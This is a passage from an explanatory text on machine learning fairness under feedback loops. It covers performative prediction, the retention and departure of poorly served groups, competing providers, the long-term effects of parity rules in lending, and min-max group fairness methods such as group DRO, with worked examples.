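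The threshold can also move as visits change. In another simulation, the threshold started at 53%, just above the popular class's 50% share, and visits from both classes rose. The threshold then fell to 49%, and the niche users began to leave. So early growth in both groups is weak evidence that the loop is harmless.

### Why a stable model can be unfair

Performative prediction is a general framework for describing such loops. Retraining leaves a performatively stable model unchanged, but a stable model is not necessarily the best one to deploy. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) therefore also defines a performatively optimal model, which has the lowest performative risk. The performative risk of a model θ is its expected loss on D(θ), the distribution that results from deploying θ.

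The stable and optimal models can differ. Suppose a feature x is −1 or +1, and a model predicts that a coin lands heads with probability 1/2 + θx. The prediction influences the coin, whose true probability of heads is 1/2 + 0.2x + 0.2θx. A stable model must predict the probability that it brings about, so θ = 0.2 + 0.2θ, which gives θ = 0.25. The optimal model has θ = 1/3. Its predictions are further from 1/2 than the true probabilities, but they make the coin more predictable, which lowers the expected squared loss from the stable model's 0.188 to 0.183.

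In the original framework of performative prediction, the population responds to each model as if it were the first one deployed. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "stateful" for the alternative, in which the response also depends on the current state of the population. A model of retention has to be stateful, because the number of users next round depends on how many there are now. Stability then requires both the deployed model and the population to stay the same from one round to the next.

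Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction*, show how unfair a stable solution can be. Group a makes up 70% of users and sits at 1, group b makes up 30% and sits at 0, and the loss is squared distance. If p is group a's share, average-loss training gives θ = p, so a's loss is (1 − p)² and b's is p². Each round, a's share rises by a tenth of the difference:

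p(next) = p + 0.1 × [p² − (1 − p)²] = p + 0.1 × (2p − 1).

The majority share rises from 0.70 to 0.74, 0.788, 0.846, 0.915 and 0.998 over five rounds. Its distance from one half grows by a factor of 1.2 every round. In the sixth round the formula gives a share above 1, meaning group b has no members left. This example has no newcomers to keep a few members of group b in the data.

At the end, θ = 1 and every remaining user has a loss of 0. Retraining no longer changes the model, so it is performatively stable. It would give any returning member of group b a loss of 1, but the data no longer contain anyone from that group. Aiming for the performative optimum, the lowest long-run average loss, would not help either. The average cannot go below 0, so a developer who foresaw the whole process would still end up with only one group.

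An equal split with θ = 1/2 is performatively stable too, and it is fair. But any imbalance grows with retraining, so the model will not stay there. The same is true of θ = 0 in the symmetric example. Performative stability means only that retraining leaves a model unchanged when nothing disturbs the population. It does not guarantee that the system returns to that model after a disturbance, or that the groups have equal losses.

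A stable model can be unfair even if nobody leaves. In Jin and colleagues' second example, the groups keep their 70% and 30% shares. Scores in both groups start out spread evenly between 0 and 1, and people who start at 0.5 or above are qualified. People can raise their scores in response to the model, but group a has far more resources to do so. The developer raises the cut-off in response, and after repeated retraining it settles at 0.625. Group a's scores have then risen by 0.125, so the cut-off classifies everyone in that group correctly. Group b's scores have hardly moved, so the model wrongly rejects some qualified members and is 88% accurate for that group. Lowering the cut-off slightly would correct some errors in group b but cause more than twice as many in group a, so training on average loss doesn't lower it.

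### Whether badly served people leave

The retention model assumes that people respond to loss by leaving, but the evidence for this is limited. Hashimoto and colleagues had crowd workers retype tweets with an autocomplete system and asked whether they would use its suggestions in their own writing. They counted a "yes" as staying and did not observe whether anyone left. The workers represented the groups whose tweets they retyped but did not necessarily belong to them. The workers' comments also suggested that they valued help with slang more than help with common words, a preference that the training loss did not capture.

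Shashidhar and colleagues analysed records of about 410 million real user interactions with a commercial music service. They counted users as having left after 30 days without activity. Close to half of the users who mostly played niche items left, compared with about a quarter of those who mostly played popular ones. Users who left also tended to click on items further down the list of recommendations, which suggests that the service ranked what they wanted too low. The theory predicts this pattern, but the evidence is correlational. People with niche tastes may be quicker to leave any music service, and the researchers did not test this by varying the quality of recommendations. Their model, when fitted to the data, also predicted that niche users would leave, but it assumes that bad recommendations drive users away, which is the claim in question.

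A disadvantaged group does not always leave. *Fighting discrimination with reputation* (2026) follows drivers who publish listings and collect reviews on an online platform where minority drivers faced a disparity. Among established drivers, the odds of receiving no further reviews were about 12% lower for minority drivers than for others. New drivers were much more likely to quit than established ones, but the study found no evidence that this difference was larger for minority drivers. The case does not refute the retention model, because the disparity was not a model's prediction error, but it shows that worse treatment and higher departure rates need not go together, perhaps because some people have fewer alternatives.

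Loss is also only one of many things that affect whether people stay. On Reddit, *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) found that people who commented more and interacted with more users were more likely to remain, while the polarity of their opinions made almost no difference after accounting for this activity. On dating sites, users may leave because they get too few matches. *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (2026) reports that, in experiments that include data from a major dating platform, rankings designed to retain users kept significantly more of them than rankings that maximised matches or applied fairness objectives. For loans and jobs, Zhang and colleagues suggest that retention may depend on the rate of rejection rather than on error. Wrongly approving a loan applicant counts as an error, but gives the applicant little reason to go elsewhere.

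A developer who wants to know whether this loop is operating should therefore measure each group's retention separately, and ideally vary the quality of the service at random. Members of a group with low average loss may still leave if they care about something the loss doesn't measure.

### When people can choose another provider

In the basic model, people who leave disappear. But some people cannot leave because they have no alternative. A patient may have only one local hospital, and someone claiming a state benefit has only one office to apply to. Such people stay in the data however badly they are served, so their share does not fall and this feedback loop does not start. Their loss can still stay high indefinitely.

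When people can switch to another provider, leaving can be good for them. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) studies groups that divide their time among several providers. Groups shift towards providers that give them lower loss, and each provider retrains to lower the average loss of its current users. These steps never raise the total loss, weighted by each group's size and the time it spends with each provider. In a stable outcome, each group uses a single provider, except in a fragile case where all the providers a group uses serve it as well as possible.

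In the symmetric example, two providers that start slightly apart will each attract one group. One provider moves to −1 and the other to +1, and both groups end up with zero loss. With a single provider, even the min-max choice gives each group a loss of 1. The feedback that drives a minority away from one provider also helps another provider learn to serve it.

But a small group can still be stuck with a high loss. In an example adapted from the same paper, two groups at 0 and 1 each make up 45% of the population, a third group at 5 makes up 10%, and there are two providers. The arrangement with the lowest average loss, 0.225, has one provider at 0.5 for the two large groups and the other at 5. In another stable arrangement, the first provider serves only the group at 0, and the second serves the other two from their mean, 1.73. The small group then has a loss of 10.7, and the average loss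 is 1.31. No group can lower its loss by switching, and the small group's loss would rise to 25 if it did. Neither provider can lower its average loss by moving as long as its users stay the same.

A third provider at 5 would solve the small group's problem, but adding providers does not help every group. In simulations with 50 groups, Dean and colleagues found that total loss fell as providers split in two, but some groups' losses rose in the process.

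Competition between providers can also spread data too thinly. Ginart, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Competing AI*, simulated providers that learn only from the users who choose them, with a fixed total number of users. Adding providers helped at first, because users could pick one that suited them, but with too many, each had too few examples to be accurate. In one experiment on recognising hand postures, users got the best predictions with 16 providers. The benefit also depended on how well users could tell which provider would be right for them.

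*Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) assumes that users go to a favourite provider out of habit with probability τ and otherwise choose the one with the lowest loss for them. It proves that if τ is at least one half, there are markets in which some provider ends up with an arbitrarily high loss over the whole population, even though a model that serves everyone well exists. The provider fits its model to its regular users, so others avoid it, and it never gets the data it needs to attract them. A possible remedy is to train partly on the predictions of rivals that serve those people well.

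A provider's model can have a high loss over the whole population without harming anyone, as long as the people it would serve badly use a different provider. This becomes a problem when their provider closes or raises its prices, because the remaining providers have learned nothing about them. Competition therefore protects a minority only while at least one provider serves it well and its members can find and use that provider. If there is only one provider, protection has to come from how it trains its model, either with fairness rules or by reducing the loss of the worst-off group.

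## Whether fairness rules at each step keep groups equal later

A fairness rule usually requires some statistic to be equal across groups each time a model makes decisions. People who adopt such a rule often assume that equal treatment now will help the disadvantaged group later. Research on long-term fairness tests that assumption by following how decisions affect people (surveyed in *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*, Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024). The usual example is lending, because a loan changes the borrower's credit record, which lenders then use for their next decision.

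Two rules appear in most of this work. Demographic parity requires a lender to approve the same share of each group. Equality of opportunity requires equal true positive rates, so the same share of the people who would repay must get loans in each group. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply, and 80 people in the first group and 40 in the second would repay. If the lender approves 60 people in the first group, demographic parity requires 60 approvals in the second, so at least 20 loans there go to people who will default. Under equality of opportunity, a lender who approves 60 of the 80 people who would repay in the first group must approve 30 of the 40 in the second.

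Neither rule fixes how many loans the lender makes. A lender who refused everyone would satisfy both, so the effect of either rule depends on how the lender chooses to comply.

### When a loan harms the borrower

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, study one round of lending by a bank that maximises its profit within whichever rule it must follow. In their simulations, repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. For someone who repays with probability p, the expected change is

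75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150,

which is positive only if p is above 2/3. Suppose the bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. Counting the earnings from one repaid loan as 1, its expected profit is p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4, so it breaks even at p = 0.8. Applicants between 2/3 and 0.8 would on average gain from loans that the bank refuses them. For applicants below 2/3, a loan lowers the expected score.

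In this model, a bank that cares only about profit never lowers a group's average score, because everyone it approves has at least an 80% chance of repaying. But it turns down people whose chance is between 2/3 and 80%, and lending to them would also raise the average. If the bank approves more and more of a group, starting with the best applicants, the group's average score rises until the bank reaches people with a 2/3 chance of repaying, then falls, and may end up lower than it began. Liu and colleagues call this relationship the outcome curve. A parity rule moves the disadvantaged group along the curve, sometimes to a better point and sometimes far past the peak.

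An invented example shows how this can happen. There are three kinds of applicant, and the minority makes up 10% of the total.

| Chance of repaying | Share of majority | Share of minority | Expected score change from a loan | Bank's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 20% | +52.5 | +0.5 |
| 70% | 0% | 20% | +7.5 | −0.5 |
| 20% | 20% | 60% | −105 | −3 |

These are the results of following each rule in the most profitable way. The last column is an average over the whole minority, including people without loans.

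| Rule | Majority approved | Minority approved | Minority's average score change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (profit only) | 80% | 20% | +10.5 |
| Equality of opportunity | 61% | 40% | +12 |
| Demographic parity | 80% | 80% | −30 |

Under demographic parity, the bank can either refuse good majority applicants or approve bad minority ones. Above an approval rate of 40%, the bank loses 3 on each additional minority loan and earns 0.5 on each additional majority loan. But the majority is nine times as large, so the gain (0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45) outweighs the loss (0.1 × 3 = 0.3). The bank therefore lends to minority applicants who will probably default.

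If the minority made up 20% of applicants, the loss would outweigh the gain, so the bank would approve 40% of each group and the minority's average score would rise by 12 points. The same rule harms a minority with a 10% share. Equality of opportunity is safer here but can still do harm. If the minority made up 5% of applicants, the bank would approve 88% of the minority under this rule and lower its average score by about 39 points. Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, either rule harms a disadvantaged group that is small enough.

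Equality of opportunity can also lead a bank to lend too little to a group. If the group contains a few excellent applicants and many very weak ones, a profit-seeking bank may already approve most of the group's good borrowers, so equalising true positive rates could reduce its lending to that group.

Liu and colleagues applied the model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. With the four-to-one ratio of losses to earnings, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers. Equality of opportunity raised it by about as much as profit maximisation did. With a ratio of ten to one, which moves the bank's break-even point to 91%, neither rule caused a decline. The scores and repayment rates are real, but the researchers chose the score changes of +75 and −150 and assumed that a refusal does not affect a person's score. If a bank underestimates the minority's ability to repay,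 it already lends the group too little, so a parity rule is more likely to help.

A more direct approach is to raise the disadvantaged group's average score as far as possible within a limit on lost profit. In the example, the bank's only change would be to lend to the minority applicants with a 70% chance of repaying. The minority would gain 12 points, as under equality of opportunity, but the majority would lose no loans and the bank would lose less than 3% of its profit. The bank would need a good estimate of how loans affect people, which a parity rule does not require.

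### Parity that disappears after deployment

In Liu and colleagues' model, a fairness rule can do harm even while the bank satisfies it. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (Mishler and Dalmasso, 2022) shows that a predictive model may also stop satisfying a fairness rule once it is in use, even if the population stays the same.

In their example, a loan multiplies an applicant's odds of becoming a homeowner by ten, which raises the probability for low-income applicants from 30% to 81%. Lenders at first approve 30% of low-income applicants in both groups, and about 45% of all low-income applicants become homeowners. A model that predicts that no low-income applicant will become a homeowner is therefore right 55% of the time in each group. Loan officers then try to help the disadvantaged group by approving 80% of its low-income applicants. About 71% of the low-income applicants in that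 group now become homeowners, so the model's negative predictions are right only 29% of the time for this group, but still 55% for the other. By this measure the model has become unfair, although the disadvantaged group is better off.

Demographic parity depends only on the model's predictions, so it isn't lost when officers approve more people. Error rates and true positive rates also depend on what happens to people afterwards, so parity in these can disappear. Mishler and Dalmasso recommend judging predictions against what would have happened without the loan, which does not change when officers approve more people. But nobody observes that outcome for someone who got a loan, so the developer has to estimate it.

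Rates can also be equal between groups in every round but unequal over the whole period. In *ML-fairness-gym* (2020), Srinivasan, a software engineer at Google, describes simulations by D'Amour and colleagues in which this happened. Suppose a bank approves 40% of good borrowers in both groups in one year and 80% in the next. If group A has 100 good borrowers in the first year and 300 in the second, the bank approves 280 of the 400, or 70%. If group B has 300 and then 100, the bank approves 200 of the 400, or 50%. Group B does worse because most of its good borrowers applied in the stricter year.

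Chance can also undo parity. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) models groups with equal advantages. In the model, the groups are equal on average in the long run, but random events drive them apart for a time. If one group has even a very small advantage from network effects, the separation can become permanent. A developer who achieves demographic parity therefore still has to check whether it lasts.

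### Parity rules and who stays

The models so far assume that the same people keep applying. Zhang and colleagues, whose result on runaway group shares came up earlier, also studied the effects of parity rules when people can leave. In their model, a developer sets a score threshold for each group and approves everyone above it. Without a fairness rule, the developer would choose the threshold that minimises each group's loss, and the groups' shares would not affect the thresholds.

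Demographic parity, equal false positive rates and a single threshold for everyone each tie the two groups' thresholds together. Moving one group's threshold towards its best value then moves the other's away from its best value. A developer who minimises average loss will choose a compromise that favours the larger group. In this model, the fairness rule itself therefore makes a group's loss depend on its share, which creates a feedback loop.

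Zhang and colleagues prove that if people leave because of high loss, a group's share that starts to fall under any of these three rules keeps falling. Their proof assumes that qualified and unqualified people have sufficiently distinct scores. In simulations, one group came to dominate even in cases where the other had more newcomers. The decline can be faster if people's scores slowly change in response to the decisions.

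Requiring equal loss avoids this, because groups with equal losses leave at equal rates, and their sizes then settle at the ratio of their arrivals. But if one group is harder to predict, the developer can equalise losses only by using a worse threshold for the other group. The harder-to-predict group's loss is no lower than it would be without the rule, and that group keeps its share because more members of the other group leave.

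Equalising loss also works only if loss is what makes people leave. If loan applicants leave because they are refused, equal approval rates (demographic parity) should keep departure rates equal. *Long-term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, which simulates applicants who can opt out, reports that a causal definition of fairness kept retention balanced and reduced long-term unfairness. *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (2020) finds that even when people stay, the same rule can raise or lower the share of a group that is qualified, depending on how people respond to decisions.

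### When a fairer policy also suits the lender

These studies show how fairness rules can fail. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, instead look for conditions under which giving fairness too little weight is bad for lender and borrowers alike. Their lender chooses a threshold for each group to minimise

(1 − λ) × lender's loss + λ × unfairness,

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. Each group also has a cost, which is either the share of its members whom the lender refuses or the share whom it refuses although they would have repaid. There are two ways to turn these costs into a measure of unfairness. The Rawlsian measure is the higher of the two groups' costs. This is a worst-group loss, but one that counts refusals instead of all prediction errors. The egalitarian measure is the difference between the groups' costs. If the cost is the refusal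 rate, a difference of zero is demographic parity.

On existing data, every value of λ gives a defensible compromise, because the lender cannot improve one objective without worsening the other. Once the lender uses its policy, repayment raises a borrower's score, default lowers it, and refusal lowers it or leaves it unchanged. When people reapply, the lender uses the same policy on a population that the policy has helped to shape. One policy dominates another if, when people reapply, it is at least as good on both objectives and better on at least one.

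A fairer policy can dominate because of applicants near the break-even point. Suppose a repaid loan earns 1 and a default loses 5, so the lender breaks even at a repayment probability of 5/6. If an applicant at that point repays a first loan and their chance of repaying another rises to 92%, the next loan has an expected profit of 0.92 − 5 × 0.08 = 0.52. If they default, the lender can refuse them next time. Approving them now is therefore worth 5/6 × 0.52, or about 0.43, in the next round, while refusing them is worth nothing.

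Suppose the lender lowers its threshold by a small amount, d. The number of extra borrowers and the average direct loss on each are both proportional to d, so the total direct loss is proportional to d². The gain from borrowers who improve is proportional to d, so it exceeds the loss when d is small enough.

Valdrighi and colleagues turn this into a theorem. With the Rawlsian measure, there is a positive value of λ below which a fairer policy dominates every choice, provided that:

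- approving a disadvantaged applicant at the break-even point leaves them, on average, in a state that costs the lender less than if it had refused them;
- a refusal does not damage people's prospects more than a default does, which matters only if the groups' costs count wrongful refusals alone.

For a lender who counts only profits and losses on actual loans, the first condition holds whenever repaying one loan makes a person more likely to repay another.

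The egalitarian measure needs two further conditions. First, the lender's gain from the disadvantaged group must outweigh its loss from the advantaged one, because a lender can also narrow the gap by refusing more people in the advantaged group, some of whom would have repaid and become better customers. Second, the disadvantaged group must not overtake the other after the decisions take effect, since that could open a gap in the opposite direction. Neither problem arises with the Rawlsian measure, because a higher λ never reduces approvals in either group.

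The researchers tested this on the 2003 credit scores, with 500,000 simulated applicants, 88% of them white and 12% Black. They assumed that repayment adds 75 points to a score, default removes 150 and refusal removes 50. Under the Rawlsian measure, the threshold for white applicants stayed near 600 while the threshold for Black applicants fell, and the lender's later loss fell as λ rose from 0 to about 0.2. Under the egalitarian measure, the white threshold rose to 700 at λ close to 0.4. The profit lost on white applicants outweighed the gain from Black applicants, and the lender did best by ignoring fairness.

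The benefit of fairness under the Rawlsian measure depended on how much repayment helped borrowers. With λ = 0, the threshold for Black applicants was about 655. The table shows the weight below which a fairer policy dominated every choice and the threshold for Black applicants at that weight.

| Points gained by repaying | Minimum sensible λ | Threshold for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 0.09 | 620 |
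| 75 | 0.19 | 580 |
| 150 | 0.27 | 550 |

These results probably overstate the lender's gain, because they count its loss on the changed population but not on the extra loans in the first round. That first-round loss is tiny when the threshold changes slightly, but a cut from 655 to 580 is a large change. The assumed penalty for refusal also makes loans look better for borrowers. If refusal lowers a person's score by 50 points, a loan gives them a higher expected score than a refusal when their chance of repaying is above 44%, compared with 67% if there is no penalty. The penalty doesn't affect the lender's results, because the lender would refuse the same people again with or without it.

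### Better accuracy because borrowers decline

Valdrighi and colleagues also warn that prediction error can be a misleading way to judge a feedback loop, because it can fall when people become worse off. Suppose a lender cares only about accuracy, and an applicant has a 50% chance of repaying, so either decision has a 50% chance of being wrong. If the lender approves the loan, repayment would leave the applicant's chance of repaying in future at 50%, but default would reduce it to 10%. After a default, the lender could refuse the next loan with only a 10% chance of being wrong. Approving the first loan therefore lowers the expected error on the next decision from 50% to 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30%, because the applicant might then be in serious financial trouble and easier to predict.

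The researchers found the same effect in the credit data when they assumed that repayment never raises a score, default lowers it by 150 points and refusal has no effect. As λ rose, the lender approved more Black applicants who were more likely to default than repay. Their average chance of repaying fell afterwards, and the lender's accuracy improved. Accuracy did not improve for a lender who counted only profits and losses on actual loans.

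Counting wrongful refusals has a similar flaw. If refusals damage people's prospects badly enough, fewer of the people refused would have repaid, so the count of wrongful refusals falls. A lower group loss after several rounds may mean that the model serves the group better, or that the group's members have become worse off in a way that makes their outcomes easier to predict. To tell which, a developer has to measure what happened to the people as well as the model's errors.

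### Equal decisions or equal outcomes

If equal decisions can lead to unequal outcomes, a lender could aim for equal outcomes directly. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches. Its lender uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out decisions and learns which ones bring the highest reward over time. This suits problems where decisions affect later applicants. According to Valdrighi and colleagues, earlier methods of this kind needed either to know how decisions change people or to run random experiments, which are hard to defend in cases such as bail.

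The simulation has 12,000 men and 12,000 women, with starting wealth based on an American income dataset in which men are wealthier. People who repay a loan become richer. Groups apply more often when they are wealthier or have had many recent approvals. The lender earns a reward for profit and for one of several fairness goals. Some goals concern decisions, measured by the approval rate among creditworthy applicants, and others concern outcomes, measured by average wealth. The table gives averages over ten runs for a learner that accounts for how its decisions change who applies.

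| Lender's goal besides profit | Profit (millions) | Final wealth gap | Men's wealth gain divided by women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.50 | 1,181 | 4.67 |
| Smaller gap in approval rates | 7.44 | 1,087 | 3.98 |
| Higher approval rate for the worse-off group | 6.71 | 208 | 1.23 |
| Smaller gap in wealth | 4.91 | 47 | 1.05 |
| More wealth for the worse-off group | 1.27 | 3,082 | 0.10 |

Penalising the gap in approval rates between creditworthy men and women achieved little. The lender soon closed that gap, and the penalty then had almost no effect on its decisions. But men started out wealthier and applied more often, so they received about four times as many loans per person. The share of women who got a loan in each period eventually fell to 1.8%. Penalising the wealth gap worked much better, because the penalty kept affecting decisions as long as the gap tended to reopen, but it reduced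 the lender's profit by about a third.

In Palit and colleagues' experiments, outcome parity worked better only when the lender penalised the gap between groups directly. This supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that long-term fairness requires parity of outcomes. When the goal was to help the worse-off group, targeting approval rates left a much smaller average wealth gap than targeting wealth, though the results varied widely between runs. Targeting the worse-off group's wealth made women's wealth grow about ten times as much as men's and left a large gap. The researchers attribute this to a one-sided learning signal, since the goal does not include the better-off group's wealth.

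The results also depended on the learning method. A standard learner, which ignored how its decisions affected applications, ended up approving nearly everyone under most goals. Men still applied more, and the wealth gap exceeded 3,000.

According to Palit and colleagues, D'Amour and colleagues found that a lender who followed equality of opportunity harmed the disadvantaged group in the long run, while a profit-maximising lender did not. In *Simulating Eutopia*, both kinds of lender left women far behind. The results may differ because D'Amour and colleagues used a fixed pool of applicants, whereas women in *Simulating Eutopia* could apply less and less.

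*FairSense* (2025), which also simulates lending, points out that such results are only as valid as the simulated environment. In *Simulating Eutopia*, a default costs the lender money but leaves the borrower no poorer, so a loan can help borrowers but never harm them. Under the wealth-gap penalty, nearly everyone eventually got a loan, while the goals based on approval rates left 15% to 26% of each group without one. If a default lowered the borrower's credit score by 150 points, as Liu and colleagues assumed, lending this widely would lower the expected score of everyone whose chance of repaying was below two thirds.

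## Minimising the worst group's loss when the groups are known

Unlike parity rules, min-max training ignores the gaps between groups and looks only at the worst-group loss. With K groups, its objective is

min over θ of max over k of R_k(θ).

The developer needs to know each training example's group, but the finished model can make predictions without group information. As Diana, Gill and colleagues point out in *Minimax Group Fairness* (2020), this matters in credit and insurance, where the law may forbid a model to use characteristics such as race. The groups can also overlap, so one model can protect women, Black people and Black women at the same time.

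### A game between a learner and an adversary

The highest group loss, R_max(θ), is awkward to minimise directly because the group with that loss can change whenever the model does. Weighting the groups avoids this difficulty. Suppose a learner chooses θ to minimise the weighted loss q_1 R_1(θ) + … + q_K R_K(θ), while an adversary chooses the weights q_k to maximise it. The weights are never negative and add up to one, so the weighted loss can't exceed the highest group loss, and it equals that loss when the adversary puts all the weight on the worst-off group. The adversary's best reply to any model therefore produces a weighted loss of exactly R_max(θ), so the learner minimises the worst-case weighted loss by choosing the min-max model.

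Diana and colleagues solve the game by playing it many times. The adversary starts with each group's share of the population as its weight. Each round then has two steps:

1. The learner finds the model with the lowest weighted loss.
2. The adversary multiplies each group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a step size, and rescales the weights to add up to one.

Computer scientists call this the multiplicative-weights method. In the earlier example, 90% of people are at −1 and 10% are at +1. The learner's best reply is the weighted mean, which is the minority's weight minus the majority's. With η = 0.5, the first three rounds go as follows.

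| Round | Majority weight | Minority weight | Model θ | Majority loss | Minority loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.100 | −0.80 | 0.04 | 3.24 |
| 2 | 0.645 | 0.355 | −0.29 | 0.50 | 1.66 |
| 3 | 0.504 | 0.496 | −0.01 | 0.98 | 1.02 |

The first model is the same as average-loss training would produce. The adversary then multiplies the majority's weight by e^0.02, giving 0.918, and the minority's by e^1.62, giving 0.505. It divides both by their total to get the weights for round 2. By round 3 the model has almost reached the min-max choice of 0.

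A step size of 0.5 happens to work very well in this example. With a step size of 2, the adversary's updates are too large, and the model ends up jumping between about −0.96 and +0.96 forever.

Diana and colleagues prove that T = ln K/(2ε²) rounds are enough to bring the worst-group loss within ε of the lowest possible value, assuming that losses lie between 0 and 1 and that the learner finds the best weighted model in each round. For ε = 0.01, this is about 3,500 rounds with two groups and about 23,000 with 100. These counts apply when the adversary starts from equal weights. If it starts from population shares, the standard bound replaces ln K with the logarithm of one over the smallest share, so having a very small group increases the number of rounds needed.

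The guarantee covers a random choice among all T models, not the last model alone. In the example, picking one of the first three models at random gives the minority an expected loss of 1.97, although the third model alone gives it 1.02. After 100 rounds, the expected loss from a random pick is 1.03. If the loss is convex, the developer can instead average the models' parameters and use the resulting single model. A loss is convex if averaging two models' parameters never gives a higher loss than the average of their losses. Squared loss in linear regression is convex, but a classifier's error rate is not, so in practice developers train classifiers on a convex substitute, and the theorem then applies only to the substitute.

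For convex losses, there are weights that the developer could fix at the start to reach the min-max model (one half each in the example), but finding them is as hard as solving the game. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) gives a small non-convex example in which no fixed weights lead to the min-max model.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) adapts the game to neural networks, which take too long to train to be retrained thousands of times. DRO minimises the highest expected loss over an uncertainty set of distributions, and the set here contains every mixture of the known groups. For each training example, the algorithm raises the weight of the example's group, by more if the example's loss is higher. It then takes a small step in θ, which is larger if the group's weight is high. This adds less than 5% to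 the training time. For convex losses, the error of the averaged model after T steps shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many steps. This guarantee does not cover neural networks, because their losses are not convex.

### How much data the worst-off group needs

All of this assumes that the group losses are known, but a developer has to estimate them from examples. Researchers in multi-distribution learning study how many examples it takes to get within ε of the lowest possible worst-group loss. The answer depends on the number of groups, k, and on how flexible the models are. The usual measure of flexibility for classifiers is the VC dimension, d, the largest number of points that the models can label in every possible way.

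A learner needs about d/ε² examples for a single population, so learning k groups separately would take about dk/ε². *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) proves that about (d + k)/ε² are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. With d = 1,000, k = 50 and ε = 0.05, and ignoring constants, this reduces the number of examples from 20 million to 420,000. *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (2023) reached nearly the same bound at the same time. *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning* (2025) improved the bound for cases where a low worst-group error is achievable. If the best achievable worst-group error is 5%, the number of examples falls from 420,000 to 42,000.

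The saving depends on two conditions that often fail in fairness problems. First, the learner must be able to request more examples from whichever group is hardest to learn. Second, it must be free to return a random mixture of models, which a bank might find difficult to explain to an applicant refused by a randomly chosen model. If the learner has to return one model from the original set, the hardest cases still need about dk/ε² examples.

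Groups can also cost more than these formulas suggest. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, study data in which some labels are wrong at random but one classifier is the best for every group. For a single population, this kind of noise is fairly harmless, and about d/ε examples are enough. With k groups and a noise rate of one quarter, they prove that a learner needs at least on the order of

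d/ε + k × (the smaller of 1/ε² and d/ε).

With d = 1,000, 50 groups and ε = 0.01, the first term is 100,000 and the second is 500,000. The second term comes from checking the model on each group. Telling an error rate of 25% from one of 26% takes about 10,000 examples, and the learner has to do this for every group because the model might do badly on any of them. The result holds even if the learner is allowed to give each group its own classifier.

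Most developers have a fixed dataset and cannot get more examples from the smallest group. In that case, the generalisation bound of Diana and colleagues limits the difference between a group's training loss and its true loss to roughly √(d/n), where n is the number of examples from that group. If one group has 50 examples and another has 5,000, the bound is about ten times looser for the small group, and reweighting its 50 examples adds no information.

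### Why equal losses can be worse for everyone

In the worked example, the min-max model gives both groups the same loss. That is common when two groups pull a model in opposite directions, but the min-max objective does not require it. Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, distinguish three properties that a model can have:

- its group losses are equal;
- its worst-group loss is as low as possible (min-max);
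- no other available model lowers one group's loss without raising another's (Pareto efficiency).

A model with equal losses across groups is never better for any group than the min-max model. If every group has the same loss, that loss is also the worst-group loss, so it can't be below the min-max value. Under the min-max model, no group's loss is above that value.

Equalising errors can therefore make better-off groups worse off without helping anyone. Diana and colleagues found this in Seoul bicycle-hire records, where the model predicts hourly demand and the groups are the four seasons. Moving from the min-max model to one with equal errors raised the errors for winter and autumn to the level of the worst season and left those for spring and summer unchanged.

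On COMPAS, a set of American arrest records, equalising error rates across groups defined by race and sex gave every group a higher error rate than the min-max model did. The min-max model's error rates ranged from 29.5% to about 32.5%, while the equalised rates were all between 38% and 39%. The equalising method found no other way to make the rates match with these classifiers.

Minimising the worst group's loss sometimes gives the same result as equalising losses or minimising average loss. *Scalable Min-Max Optimization via Primal-Dual Exact Pareto Optimization* (2025) proves that a model with equal loss for every group also minimises the worst group's loss if no other model is better for all groups. *OxonFair* (2024), a software toolkit for fairness, reports a case in which average-loss training already gave the lowest worst-group loss, so min-max methods produced indistinguishable results.

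A min-max model can leave a group with a higher loss than necessary. If one model gives two groups losses of 0.3 and 0.2 and another gives them 0.3 and 0.1, both have a worst-group loss of 0.3, so they score equally on the min-max objective. Martinez and colleagues avoid this by choosing only among Pareto-efficient models.

Noise causes a more serious problem, which Pareto efficiency does not solve. Suppose the minority in the worked example is spread out around +1 with a variance of 4. Its loss is then (1 − θ)² + 4, which is at least 4 for any θ. Average-loss training would still give −0.8, but the min-max choice moves from 0 to +1, where both groups have a loss of 4. The majority's loss rises from 1 to 4 because the minority became harder to predict.

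A developer can avoid this by comparing each group's loss with the lowest loss any model could achieve for that group, which moves the choice back to 0. The developer then has to estimate that lowest loss for every group. Hanashiro and colleagues show that competing with those unknown minimums takes more data than competing with a single worst-case target.

Instead of finding the full min-max solution, developers can use a second algorithm from Diana and colleagues, which minimises the average loss while keeping every group's loss below a chosen limit. On COMPAS, the researchers applied the limit to false positives (people wrongly predicted to reoffend). Eliminating false positives gave an overall error rate of 44%, and allowing up to 5% in each group reduced it to 39%.

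### Why large networks can gain little

A large neural network can often fit all its training examples almost perfectly. Every group's training loss is then close to zero, so the objectives of average-loss training and group DRO are both nearly minimised, whatever the adversary's weights. The network can still do badly on new members of a small group, because it may have memorised the few in its training data.

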